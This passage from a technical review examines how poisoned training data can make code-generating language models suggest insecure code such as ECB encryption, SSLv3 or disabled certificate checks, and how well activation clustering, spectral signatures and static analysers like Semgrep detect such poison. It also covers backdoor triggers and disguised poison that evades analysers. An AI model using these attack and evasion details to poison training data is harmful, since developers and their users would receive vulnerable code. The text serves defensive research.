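If the difference is large at only 5 of 50 positions, averaging makes it ten times smaller. Averaging shrinks the difference between an SSL program and a list-sorting program less, because those programs differ at nearly every position. Taking the most unusual position instead of the average, as Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi did with their context vectors, would avoid this dilution.

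Detection also requires the flaw to look unusual. `False` is one of the most common words in Python, and a smaller encryption key size is just another number. A model trained on enough poison has also learned to give the insecure choice a high probability. Including the code therefore makes detection possible in principle, but the poison may still not stand out.

### Schuster and colleagues' test on code completion

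Schuster and colleagues had already tried spectral signatures and activation clustering on representations that include the code. Their models complete partly written programs, so each training sample is a single file without a separate description. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia, a smaller recurrent network that reads a program as a sequence of syntax-tree nodes. They trained both models on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories.

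The detection tests covered triggerless attacks, which affect all files, and targeted attacks, which work only in files from a chosen company or developer. The attacks promoted the insecure ECB encryption mode and SSLv3, an outdated and insecure version of the SSL protocol.

The triggerless attack worked much better on GPT-2 than on Pythia. After poisoned files were added to the training data, the share of test files in which GPT-2 suggested ECB first rose from 0% to 100%, and the share for SSLv3 rose from 2.2% to 90.5%. With Pythia, the share for SSLv3 rose from 0% to 39.5%, and ECB was almost never the first suggestion.

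To test the detectors, Schuster and colleagues ran clean and poisoned files through the poisoned model and recorded its last hidden state. They ran activation clustering with Chen and colleagues' original settings, and spectral signatures with only the top singular vector. In this set-up, both methods need examples of poison for calibration, so the researchers gave the defender some of the attacker's own files, which a real defender wouldn't have.

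The table gives each method's recall and false positive rate. The two are equal for a detector that flags files at random.

| Model and insecure choice | Affected files | Clustering: recall | Clustering: false positives | Spectral: recall | Spectral: false positives |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, ECB | All | 86.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | All | 75.0% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 48.8% |
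| Pythia, ECB | All | 100.0% | 87.5% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | All | 100.0% | 33.6% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-2, ECB | Targeted | 92.3% | 41.2% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | Targeted | 73.0% | 42.9% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Pythia, ECB | Targeted | 100.0% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 50.1% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | Targeted | 99.7% | 44.5% | 100.0% | 17.8% |

Schuster and colleagues don't give a formula for the false positive rate, but they say that either method would remove a substantial part of the legitimate training data. This suggests that they mean the share of clean files that are flagged, not the share of flagged files that are clean (the false discovery rate). If so, clustering's 33.6% for Pythia and SSLv3 means that the defender loses about a third of the clean files.

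Activation clustering did better than chance in all four triggerless tests, but by very different margins. If 1% of the training files were poisoned, the defender would discard 81% of the data in the test with GPT-2 and ECB, and the poisoned share of the remaining files would fall only to about 0.7%. In the test with GPT-2 and SSLv3, the defender would discard 45% of the data, and the poisoned share would fall to slightly under 0.5%.

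The spectral method did worse than chance in three of the four triggerless tests, the exception being Pythia with SSLv3. In that case, at the same 1% poisoning rate, fewer than 5% of the flagged samples would be poisoned, but the filter would reduce the poisoned share to about 0.03% while discarding a fifth of the clean data. A developer with plenty of code might accept that loss. Representation-based methods can therefore sometimes detect triggerless poison, but a defender can't know in advance whether they will.

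An extra shared feature in the poisoned files improved clustering against ECB but not against SSLv3. For ECB, the gap between recall and false positives grew from 5 to 51 points for GPT-2 and from 12 to 45 points for Pythia. For SSLv3, the gap stayed at 30 points for GPT-2 and shrank for Pythia. The spectral method remained at or below chance in every case except Pythia with SSLv3.

The way the researchers made the poisoned files also limits the comparison with Improta. They inserted a line that makes the insecure choice into random files, whether or not the program still worked. For SSLv3 they also added an instruction to import Python's SSL library. SSL code might therefore appear in an unrelated file, which a detector could flag even if the inserted line were secure. Comparing these files with ordinary files doesn't show whether a method can recognise the flaw. A better comparison would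 be with the same files after inserting a secure line, the equivalent of y_c.

*TrojanPuzzle* (2023), a later paper on poisoning code models, cites these results as evidence that both methods have a high false positive rate, but doesn't add a new test.

### Does the model need both an encoder and a decoder?

Both detection methods need only a vector for each sample. Improta chose the three models on the mistaken grounds that the methods apply only to models with an encoder and a decoder. But GPT-2 has no separate encoder, and the image classifiers for which researchers developed the methods don't generate text. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) describes another way to obtain the vector from a code-completion model, by averaging the last hidden layer over all the tokens in a file. It splits files too long for the model into pieces and gives each file the highest score of any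 of its pieces.

The mistake matters because it excluded the models for which the unchanged description is the smallest problem. A model like GPT-2 processes the description and the code as one sequence, so its hidden states after the flaw always reflect the flaw. Many current code generators work this way, including CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, which Yan and colleagues poisoned without a trigger. Improta's results can't simply be extended to these models to predict whether detection would succeed or fail.

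### What else limits the 2025 results

Improta didn't measure attack success, so it is uncertain how much the poison changed the models' output. Both detectors depend on what a model has learned, so they can't be expected to find poison that had no effect on the model. This is probably a minor concern for CodeT5+, which Cotroneo and colleagues successfully attacked with smaller doses, but there is no such evidence for AST-T5.

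The doubt is greatest for CodeBERT, which barely worked as a code generator in these experiments. Improta attributes its poor detection results to weak code generation and an older, less expressive design. But CodeBERT generated much better code for Cotroneo and colleagues, so the design alone can't explain why it generated such poor code here. Its encoder also worked well when Yang and colleagues used spectral signatures to find fixed triggers in their summarisation data. More likely, something went wrong in this fine-tuning, or the enlarged dataset didn't suit the added decoder. Either way, CodeBERT's results here are weak evidence about the detection methods.

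Improta describes the version of the spectral method that uses several singular vectors but doesn't report how many the experiments used. On backdoors, changing this number could turn complete failure into near-complete success. The experiments also apparently kept the number of flagged samples fixed. They therefore don't show how well the spectral method could do at its best.

The tests also differ from real use in model size and poisoning rate. All three models are small, which may have put the detectors at a disadvantage, because a larger model might separate secure and insecure code more clearly in its hidden states. The lowest poisoning rate was 5%, whereas Improta notes that attacks can succeed at rates below 3%. The higher rates favour the detectors, since *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found the spectral method ineffective at extremely low rates even when the poisoned samples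 had a trigger.

As of October 2026, Improta's test appears to have no published replication. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* came out two months later and examined far more settings, but only for attacks with a trigger. In Improta's comparison, the static analysis tool Semgrep had a higher F1 score than either spectral signatures or activation clustering at every poisoning rate tested.

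## Static analysis as a filter for poisoned code

A static analyser examines the code, so it can detect the flaw in a poisoned sample even though the description is unchanged. In Improta's test, the analyser Semgrep found about 60% of the poisoned samples at every poisoning rate. More than half of its false alarms on clean data probably involved the kinds of request that the attacker targeted.

### How a rule-based analyser works

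An analyser first parses the code into a syntax tree of function calls, arguments, assignments and other elements. A pattern rule describes part of a tree and leaves some details unspecified. A rule for the SSL flaw, for instance, could match any statement that sets `verify_mode` to `CERT_NONE`, whatever the programmer named the SSL context. The analyser compares its rules with the tree and reports every match.

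Semgrep mostly works this way, and so does Bandit, an analyser for Python. Such tools can only find what someone has written a rule for. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), which examined flaws in training data, used 686 Semgrep rules for Python, 582 of them about security. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) counted 73 rules in Bandit.

Some flaws can't be detected by examining a single statement. Inserting text into a database query is safe if the text comes from the program itself, but it can allow SQL injection if the text comes from a user. Taint analysis therefore tracks untrusted data from a source, where it enters the program, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous with untrusted data. For example, `request.args.get()` is a source because it reads a value from a web request, and running a database query is a sink. A sanitizer is a function that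 makes the data safe between the two.

If T is the set of variables that hold untrusted data before a statement, the set after it is

T′ = (T − K) ∪ G,

where K contains the variables that the statement overwrites or cleans, and G contains those to which it passes untrusted data. Gu, Yan and Yao (2026), in *PyFlow*, give the example of a web application that inserts `user_id`, a value supplied by the user, into the text of a query and then calls `db.execute(query)`. T is {user_id} at first and {user_id, query} after the insertion. The sink then receives a variable in T, so the analyser reports a flaw. If the program had sanitized `user_id` first, T would have been empty and there would be no report. When untrusted data goes into another function, the analyser continues with the matching parameter there.

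CodeQL can track data in this way. It turns a program into a database that covers its syntax, the order in which statements can run and the routes data can take, and its rules are queries on this database (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026, *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*). Semgrep also has some taint rules, but Gu and colleagues note that most of its available security rules are patterns.

### Why snippets suit pattern matching

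Many training samples are fragments, which often lack the context taint analysis needs. A snippet that puts the variable `name` into a database query may not include the line that reads `name` from a web form, and without that source, taint analysis has no flow to report. By contrast, a pattern rule for `CERT_NONE` needs only the line that contains it. Improta chose Semgrep because it can scan large numbers of small, independent snippets without compiling them.

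Time isn't a serious obstacle to filtering training data with static analysis when the patterns are simple. *DeVAIC* (Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori, 2024) presents a tool that searches Python snippets with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The tool takes 0.14 seconds per snippet on average, so one computer could check a million snippets in about 39 hours. Cotroneo and colleagues had considered filtering with static analysis mostly impractical, because the datasets are so large and the tools need complete code.

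Missing context can also affect pattern rules. In an example from the DeVAIC paper, a language model's program called `yaml.load()`, which can execute commands hidden in the data it reads, but lacked the line `import yaml`. CodeQL, Bandit and a third analyser produced no report, and Semgrep examined the code but missed the flaw. The paper says the tools couldn't build a syntax tree without the import. But Python code with a missing import still parses, so a likelier explanation is that some tools use imports to work out which library a name refers to.

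The same example shows why a filter for training data may need different rules from a tool that protects a finished program. The program hard-codes the text it passes to `yaml.load()`, so no outsider can change it, and a taint analyser would be correct not to flag the call. As a training sample, the program could still teach a model to use `yaml.load()` on untrusted data. A pattern rule that flags the call would be more useful here, even though this program is safe.

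An analyser may also skip part of the code without failing. When Tang and colleagues ran Semgrep on C and C++ code, every run reported success, but 79% of the cases had warnings about parsing problems or time limits. A defender should therefore check these warnings before treating unflagged samples as clean.

### What Semgrep found in the poisoned dataset

Improta scanned the 1,200 training samples with Semgrep, using rules from official and community collections. These collections follow two lists of serious weaknesses, MITRE's Top 25 and the OWASP Top Ten, which concerns web applications. The analysis uses no trained model, so there is one result for each poisoning rate. The table's counts for the 15% rate are calculated from the published precision and recall.

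| Poisoning rate | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | – | – | 91 | – | – | – |
| 5% | 35 | 25 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 73 | 47 | 62 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 110 | 70 | 52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 149 | 91 | 38 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

At the 5% rate, 35 of the 115 samples Semgrep flagged were poisoned, compared with about six expected in a random choice of 115. The spectral method's best result at that rate was 17 out of about 120. Semgrep is clearly the better filter, but deleting everything it flags still leaves a poisoned share of 2.3% (25 of 1,085 samples) when the starting rate is 5%, and 9% (91 of 1,013) when it is 20%. The 2.3% share is only slightly below the 2.9% that was enough for Cotroneo and colleagues' attack on CodeT5+.

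Improta concludes from the rising F1 score that detection improves as the poisoning rate increases. But recall hardly changes, and with only 60 poisoned samples at the lowest rate, the rise from 0.58 to 0.62 could easily be due to chance. Semgrep also checks each snippet separately, so adding poisoned snippets can't help it detect the others.

The F1 score rises mainly because a larger share of the data is poisoned. Suppose Semgrep had performed exactly as it did at the 5% rate, flagging 58.3% of the poisoned samples and 7.0% of the clean ones. At the 20% rate, it would have found 140 poisoned samples, missed 100 and raised 67 false alarms. Its F1 score would then be

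2 × 140 / (2 × 140 + 100 + 67) = 0.63.

The larger share of poisoned code therefore accounts for about 0.23 of the 0.30 increase in F1. Most of the rest comes from having 38 false alarms instead of 67.

### Why the false alarms fell

Clean samples fell by 20%, from 1,200 to 960, but false alarms fell by 58%, from 91 to 38. If the attacker had replaced clean samples at random, about 73 false alarms would have remained, so Semgrep must have been unusually likely to flag the replaced samples.

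They were probably the secure counterparts of the poisoned samples. Assume, as the dataset sizes suggest, that each poisoned sample replaced the secure code for the same description and that the other 960 samples stayed the same. The 53 false alarms that disappeared must then have come from the 240 secure counterparts, and the 38 that remained from the other clean code:

- secure counterparts flagged: 53/240 = 22%
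- other clean samples flagged: 38/960 = 4%

Semgrep flagged 62% of the poisoned samples, so it does respond to the flaws. But it was also more than five times as likely to flag a secure counterpart as other clean code. One reason is probably that the counterparts handle passwords, encryption or user input, and such code contains many of the functions that security rules check for. Another may be that the researchers wrote the counterparts by repairing vulnerable snippets, so each may keep most of the original code.

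The totals give only a range for how often Semgrep was right about both versions of a snippet, flagging the poisoned one and passing the secure one. It was right about both in 96 of the 240 pairs (40%) if all 53 flagged secure versions were paired with poisoned samples that it also flagged, and in 149 pairs (62%) if none were.

The false positive rate also depends on how much of a dataset concerns security. If q is the share of samples that resemble the secure counterparts, the expected rate is 0.22q + 0.04(1 − q). In Improta's clean training set, q is 20% and the rate is 7.6%. The rate would be about 4.4% in a general collection with q = 2%, and 22% in one containing only security-related code.

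Deleting the flagged samples would therefore remove many secure examples on the targeted subjects. At the 5% rate, 60 of the 240 security-related descriptions have poisoned code and 180 have secure code. Under the same assumption, the filter removes 35 of the poisoned samples and 42 of the secure ones, so the share of poisoned samples on these subjects falls only from 25% to 15%.

### Why it misses poisoned samples

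Improta doesn't sort Semgrep's misses by cause, but in studies of other analysers, incomplete rules caused many of the errors. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) traced 350 misses and false alarms in three tools to their causes. Cases that the rules didn't cover accounted for 35.7%, compared with 14.6% for limits or errors in the tools' analysis of the code. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) tested queries written by a language model on 343 known vulnerabilities in several programming languages. The queries missed 74, including 28 because they left out a source of untrusted data or a dangerous operation.

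Sometimes the analyser has no rule for a weakness. The 2021 CodeQL release that Tang and colleagues tested had no query for "use after free", in which a C or C++ program uses memory it has already given up. The 2024 release had one. Code that passes one version of a tool can therefore fail a later version.

Missing checks are particularly hard to detect with pattern rules, because there may be no insecure statement to match. For example, a program may open any file a user names without checking whether the user is allowed to read it. To detect this flaw, a rule would have to match an ordinary `open()` call and establish that no suitable check comes before it, but programmers can write such a check in many ways.

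Even when a check is present, it may be inadequate. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) describes a program that is supposed to redirect visitors only to one trusted website. The program tests the address with a text pattern but never directly checks the host name, which determines where the visitor ends up. Static analysers didn't flag the program, even though some addresses that pass the test lead to other websites.

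Other poisoned samples use the right function with a value that is too weak, such as a 1,024-bit encryption key. A rule can catch this by comparing the value with a minimum, but only if the rule includes the minimum for that library and the analyser can work out the value. The analyser can't do so from the snippet alone if the program reads the key size from a settings file.

Finally, the flow of untrusted data may extend beyond the sample. Suppose a function inserts its parameter `name` into a database query, and another function, which isn't in the sample, passes it text from a web form. The sample contains the sink but not the source. This may be common in the PoisonPy data, because the researchers made it by cutting longer programs into short pieces. Taint analysis can also miss flows within complete programs. Gu and colleagues' own analyser missed 17 of 120 planted flaws, either because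 the data passed through library code for which the tool had too little information or because the program constructed attribute names at run time.

For these reasons, a single recall figure can be misleading. If Semgrep catches nearly every poisoned sample for some weaknesses and almost none for others, its average could still be 60%. An attacker normally targets one weakness, so the defender needs to know the recall for each weakness, but Improta doesn't report it. An attacker can also rewrite vulnerable code so that it no longer matches the rules.

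### Why it flags secure code

Some rules flag a function or library regardless of how the program uses it. For example, Bandit flags every import of `pickle`, a Python library for saving and loading data. Loading a pickle file from an untrusted source can execute harmful code, but a program that only reads its own protected files isn't at risk. Broad rules like this can produce most of the findings. In Tang and colleagues' tests on C and C++, one general Semgrep rule produced 63% of the findings that counted.

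Other false alarms occur because the analyser overlooks what makes the code safe. The email function `smtplib.SMTP()` starts an unencrypted connection, but a later call to `starttls()` can turn encryption on before the program sends anything private. A rule that checks only the first call would flag both the safe program and the unsafe one. Similarly, Cotroneo and colleagues warn about `subprocess.call()` with `shell=True`, which runs a command through the operating system's shell. This can let an attacker add commands if part of the text comes from a user, but not if the whole command is fixed in the program.

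The protection may also be outside the snippet. A function that inserts `name` into a database query may be safe because every function that calls it checks `name` first. Its snippet may be identical to the vulnerable one in the earlier example. If so, the analyser has to flag both or neither, and no change to its rules can remove both the miss and the false alarm.

### How analysers compare on Python code

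In most recent comparisons on Python, Semgrep finds more vulnerabilities than CodeQL but also flags more secure code. Firouzi and Ghafari compared both tools with human judgement on 1,080 samples written by GPT-4o. The tasks came from SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, the collections used to build PoisonPy. One reviewer checked every sample for the weakness its task was designed to test, and another checked a tenth of them. The reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the samples.

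Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Python*, tested eight analysers on two datasets, one of artificial programs and one from real projects. Gu and colleagues used the same datasets. The artificial set has 120 vulnerable programs, written by a language model, and 120 repaired versions. The real set has 108 known vulnerabilities and 98 repaired versions. The table gives results for three of the analysers. The false positive rates in the last column were calculated from the published scores and the make-up of each dataset.

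| Code tested | Tool | Precision | Recall | Secure code flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI-written samples | Semgrep | 52% | 54% | 32% |
| AI-written samples | CodeQL | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| Artificial programs | Semgrep | 83% | 66% | 13% |
| Artificial programs | CodeQL | 84% | 41% | 8% |
| Artificial programs | Bandit | 71% | 40% | 17% |
| Real projects | Semgrep | 66% | 41% | 23% |
| Real projects | CodeQL | 72% | 32% | 13% |
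| Real projects | Bandit | 60% | 28% | 20% |

Semgrep's false positive rates of 13% to 32% fit the 22% estimate for the secure counterparts in Improta's data. All secure code in these comparisons either answers a security-related task or is a repaired version of vulnerable code. The precision figures are less comparable because 39% to 52% of the samples were vulnerable, far more than in a lightly poisoned training set.

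The figures for AI-written code need some caution because Firouzi and Ghafari also report that Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on 65% of the samples and CodeQL on 61%, while the precision and recall they report imply about 63% and 68%. CodeQL's low recall is not unusual, though. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026) reports 67% precision and 39% recall for CodeQL in a test on Python programs.

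More thorough taint analysis can find more flaws when it can examine whole programs. Gu and colleagues' analyser had the highest recall of the nine tools they compared, at 86% on the artificial programs and 48% on the real ones. But it exceeded a ten-minute limit on 45 of the 206 real program versions, and it would lose much of its advantage on short snippets with no source of untrusted data.

The DeVAIC paper reports a much higher F1 score, 94%, on snippets from four code generators. The researchers were testing their own tool, whose rules they had derived from 240 published vulnerable snippets, some of them from SecurityEval. PoisonPy contains adapted SecurityEval samples, so a test on it would probably favour DeVAIC. A fairer test would use weaknesses and coding styles that were not used to write the rules.

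Tang and colleagues found that Semgrep flagged vulnerable and repaired C and C++ code at almost the same rate, 46.5% of 10,000 vulnerable cases and 47.9% of 10,000 repaired ones. They counted any sufficiently serious warning in a file that the repair had changed, so many warnings had nothing to do with the vulnerability. Newer versions of CodeQL had more than twice the F1 score of the oldest, but mainly because they flagged more cases, both vulnerable and repaired.

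Combining analysers helps in some cases. No single tool found more than about 40% of the vulnerabilities in Liu and colleagues' real projects, but the eight together found 66.7%. However, when *SecDrift* (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on AI-written Python, Bandit flagged 515 samples, including all 363 that Semgrep flagged.

Firouzi and Ghafari also found that requiring Semgrep and CodeQL to agree raised precision to 76% but lowered recall to 30%. Their figures imply that removing every sample that either tool flags would catch about 58% of the vulnerable code, only four percentage points more than Semgrep alone, and would discard about 37% of the secure code.

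## Planted flaws and ordinary flaws in real training corpora

In Improta's experiments, the poison was vulnerable code that Improta had added to the training data. Real training corpora also contain vulnerabilities that programmers wrote by accident, probably many more than an attacker would plant. A tool that finds a vulnerability in one of these corpora therefore hasn't necessarily found an attack.

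### How much insecure code is already there

*Quality In, Quality Out* gives one of the larger measurements of flaws in real training data. The researchers took about 24 million Python files from The Stack, a public collection of source code, and extracted 73 million functions with written descriptions. They dropped tests, placeholders, functions with very short descriptions and functions too long to train on efficiently. They used four fifths of the remaining data, 4.4 million pairs of description and code, as the training set and scanned it with Semgrep.

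Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%) for at least one quality problem and found syntax errors in another 0.84%. Most of the problems were unrelated to security, and more than half were departures from good practice, such as opening a text file without specifying its encoding. Security problems affected a fifth of the flagged functions (about 44,000, or 1% of the training set). About a quarter of these problems involved unsafe loading of untrusted data (CWE-502), the danger with `yaml.load()`. SQL injection and outdated algorithms such as MD5 were also among the five most common.

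Such rates depend heavily on what counts as a problem. The paper contrasts its 4.98% with earlier work by Siddiq and colleagues, who found problems in 39% to 97% of the functions in three smaller datasets. They used Pylint, which also checks style and most often flagged bad indentation and long lines. The later study had removed both by reformatting all the code.

Two of the researchers checked 400 randomly chosen Semgrep reports, and the final verdict was that 97.75% were correct. This is much higher than Semgrep's precision in the comparisons of security analysers, but only about 80 of the 400 reports would have concerned security. If all nine wrong reports were among those 80, the precision for security problems would be about 89%.

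The check doesn't show how many flaws Semgrep missed. If 90% of its security flags are correct and it finds 60% of the flaws, as in Improta's test, then about 1.5% of the functions contain a vulnerability. The true share could well be higher, since Semgrep found only 41% of the vulnerabilities in the real projects that Liu and colleagues studied.

### What filtering did to the generated code

The researchers then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on the full training set. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same data without the functions that had quality problems or syntax errors. Both models and the original wrote 551,641 functions from the same descriptions. The table also gives their scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests. The counts of security problems are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

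| | Original model | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Functions with a quality problem | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Security problems found | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Removing every function that Semgrep flagged from the fine-tuning dataset reduced security problems in the model's code by 45% and all other problems by 71%, with no significant loss of performance on HumanEval. Since the flagged functions were gone from that dataset, the model probably learned many of the remaining flaws in pre-training, on 2 trillion tokens that were mostly code. Cleaning a fine-tuning dataset may therefore leave the effects of poisoned pre-training data in place.

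The experiment used Semgrep both to select functions for removal and to check the model's output, so it shows only that the model wrote fewer flaws of the kinds Semgrep detects. Flaws that Semgrep's rules don't cover stayed in the training data, and a planted flaw of that kind would have stayed too.

### Why the code alone doesn't reveal intent

One test prompt asked for a function that creates a "hashed column" from the ID of a vehicle listing. The model trained on the full data used MD5, which Semgrep flagged as a risky algorithm, and the model trained on the filtered data used SHA-256. A training sample that pairs such a request with MD5 could come from an attacker promoting MD5, a programmer who doesn't know that it is weak, or a careful programmer who only needs a short identifier and has no attacker to worry about.

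This ambiguity suggests a general argument:

1. A careless programmer could have written the same pair of description and code as an attacker.
2. A detector that sees only the pair therefore can't recover the author's intent.
3. Only evidence from outside the pair can do so: how frequent the flaw is, whether several contributors acted together, or where the sample came from.

Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise. For a flawed pair z,

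P(attack | z) / P(accident | z) = [P(z | attack) / P(z | accident)] × [P(attack) / P(accident)].

The last ratio is the number of planted flaws divided by the number of accidental ones. If a corpus of a million samples contains 250 planted flaws and, at the estimated rate of 1.5%, 15,000 accidental ones, the odds that an attacker planted z are 1 to 60 before anyone looks at it. If attackers and careless programmers are equally likely to write z, the middle ratio is 1, and reading the code doesn't change those odds.

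A careless programmer could plausibly have written the pair in the SSL example, because programmers do sometimes turn off certificate checks to get rid of an error message. This explanation is less plausible for some other attacks. Schuster and colleagues inserted SSL code into random files, including files where it might serve no purpose. Yan and colleagues describe an attack that uses a language model to rewrite vulnerable code so that analysers miss it. A careless programmer has no reason to hide a flaw, so oddly written vulnerable code could be evidence of intent.

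Even when a careless programmer could have written the pair, an attacker may have been more likely to write it. Suppose that 1% of the accidental flaws, 150 samples, turn off certificate checks, and that all 250 planted samples do. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which raises the odds that a sample with this flaw was planted from 1:60 to 100:60. Attackers planted 250 of the 400 samples that have it, or 63%. But the defender can only calculate this by knowing that 150 such samples would be normal, and no single pair contains that information.

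Clumsy or disguised poison can therefore reveal intent on its own, but when a common flaw is written in the usual way, only evidence from outside the sample can show that it was planted. Spectral signatures and activation clustering may still work in principle, because both compare a sample with the rest of the dataset. They face a related difficulty because clean data also contains groups of unusual samples.

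### Backdoors that nobody planted

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* shows this difficulty with images. The researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures was then more likely to label any picture containing a hat as a cat. A detector would have to flag realistic, correctly labelled pictures of cats to find the attack.

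Researchers found a backdoor in the unmodified ImageNet dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else could make a model classify the picture as "tennis ball". *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) also describes backdoors that respond to features present in ordinary inputs, such as a rare car colour.

Code generators can also learn security flaws that nobody planted. A model trained on many public programs that contain `verify=False` may suggest it in response to ordinary prompts. An attacker who notices this pattern can look for the flaw in programs written with the model's help. The harm is the same as from a successful poisoning attack, but the training data contains no poisoned sample to find.

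Since a defender has to assume something, the researchers propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as a property that an input either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the average score that models give to the labels of inputs with this feature, after training on k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. A trigger should be strong, because a model knows nothing about it at first and learns it from few examples.

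To estimate strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small image classifiers per attack, each on a random subset of the training set. They used the results to score every training image and, in most tests, removed the 10% with the highest scores. After retraining, accuracy on images with the trigger was within one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images in all eight tests. The assumption initially failed in one test because, with thousands of poisoned images, one more made almost no difference to the model. The trigger appeared strong again after the researchers used smaller random subsets.

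This approach doesn't carry over easily to triggerless poison in code. The features are properties of the input, which the attack leaves unchanged, so the method could at best point to the subject. If features could also describe the code, "uses `CERT_NONE`" would be one, but samples with accidental flaws have it too. That feature may not be very strong either, since a pre-trained model has probably already learned the flaw. Training 100,000 code generators is also infeasible.

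Other methods estimate which training examples influenced a behaviour without retraining as many models. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, in tests on 25,000 fine-tuning documents, removing the 10% or 25% with the highest estimated influence often worked no better than removing documents at random. Those tests concerned broad behaviours, and a narrow coding flaw might be easier to trace.

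### Two ways to count a false alarm

A flag on an ordinary vulnerability is a false positive for someone looking for planted flaws, but a true positive for someone removing all vulnerable code from a dataset. The table shows both counts for the corpus of a million samples, assuming that the analyser flags 60% of vulnerable code and 0.1% of secure code. These rates are illustrative, but they give a total close to the 1% that Semgrep flagged in The Stack.

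| Samples | Number | Flagged | For the hunter | For the cleaner |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Planted flaw | 250 | 150 | correct | correct |
| Accidental flaw | 15,000 | 9,000 | false alarm | correct |
| Secure code | 984,750 | 985 | false alarm | false alarm |

The hunter's precision is 150/10,135, or 1.5%, while the cleaner's is 9,150/10,135, or 90%.

A better analyser would hardly help the hunter. If a share a of all samples has accidental flaws, an analyser that finds every vulnerability and never flags secure code has a precision of

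ε / (ε + a).

Here, 250 of the 15,250 reported flaws, or 1.6%, are planted. The other 15,000 are real but accidental, so finding the planted ones requires a different kind of evidence.

In Improta's test, Semgrep had a recall of about 0.6 and a false positive rate of about 0.07. At those rates, about 8% of the samples it flags would be poisoned if the poisoning rate were 1%, and about 0.9% if it were 0.1%. With 250 poisoned samples in a million, precision would fall to 0.2%, because Semgrep would find 150 of them among about 70,000 false alarms. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need almost 1,200 hours to read them all, and would still have to guess which flaws were deliberate.

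A general collection, with less security-related code, would produce fewer false alarms, but even the 1% false positive rate in the table is far too high for someone searching for planted flaws. For half the flags to be correct, a million samples could produce only 150 false alarms, a rate of 0.015%.

### How few samples an attacker might need

The example uses 250 samples because Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. Nolan's report on a few hundred documents is based on this research.

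In "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples", researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successful attack made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

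For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the same share of samples in a code dataset were poisoned, and an analyser had the 60% recall and 1% false positive rate of the hunter in the table, only about one in 10,000 flagged samples would actually be poisoned. A constant number of poisoned samples therefore becomes harder to find as datasets grow.

However, Souly and colleagues used a trigger and aimed for gibberish, and there is a specific reason to doubt that the result holds for triggerless poison. Their trigger appeared only in poisoned documents, so no amount of clean text taught the model a different response to it. Secure code for the same kind of request does teach a different response. If a model can't distinguish the poisoned requests on a subject from the n_c clean ones, its training loss is lowest when it writes the flaw with probability

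n_p / (n_p + n_c),

where n_p is the number of poisoned samples. With 250 poisoned samples and 1,000 secure ones this is 20%, but with 20,000 secure ones it is only 1.2%. As a corpus grows, it usually contains more secure examples on the subject, so the attacker might need more poison too. Subjects with few examples, such as a rarely used library, would be the cheapest to attack.

Their fine-tuning experiments don't settle this. In these experiments, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model, to answer harmful questions only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack's success, but the extra samples were unrelated, harmless requests. The number of harmful questions with a refusal always equalled the number of poisoned samples, so the ratio of direct counterexamples to poison stayed the same.

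Evidence from other attacks also doesn't settle whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters. Yan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size, so both rose together. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack on a model's attitudes that worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples as with twice as many of each, which suggests that the share mattered for that attack. To separate the two for triggerless code poison, an experiment would keep n_p fixed and vary the number of secure examples on the same subject.

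Souly and colleagues also note that they didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In one of their experiments, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

### Reported attempts to seed training data

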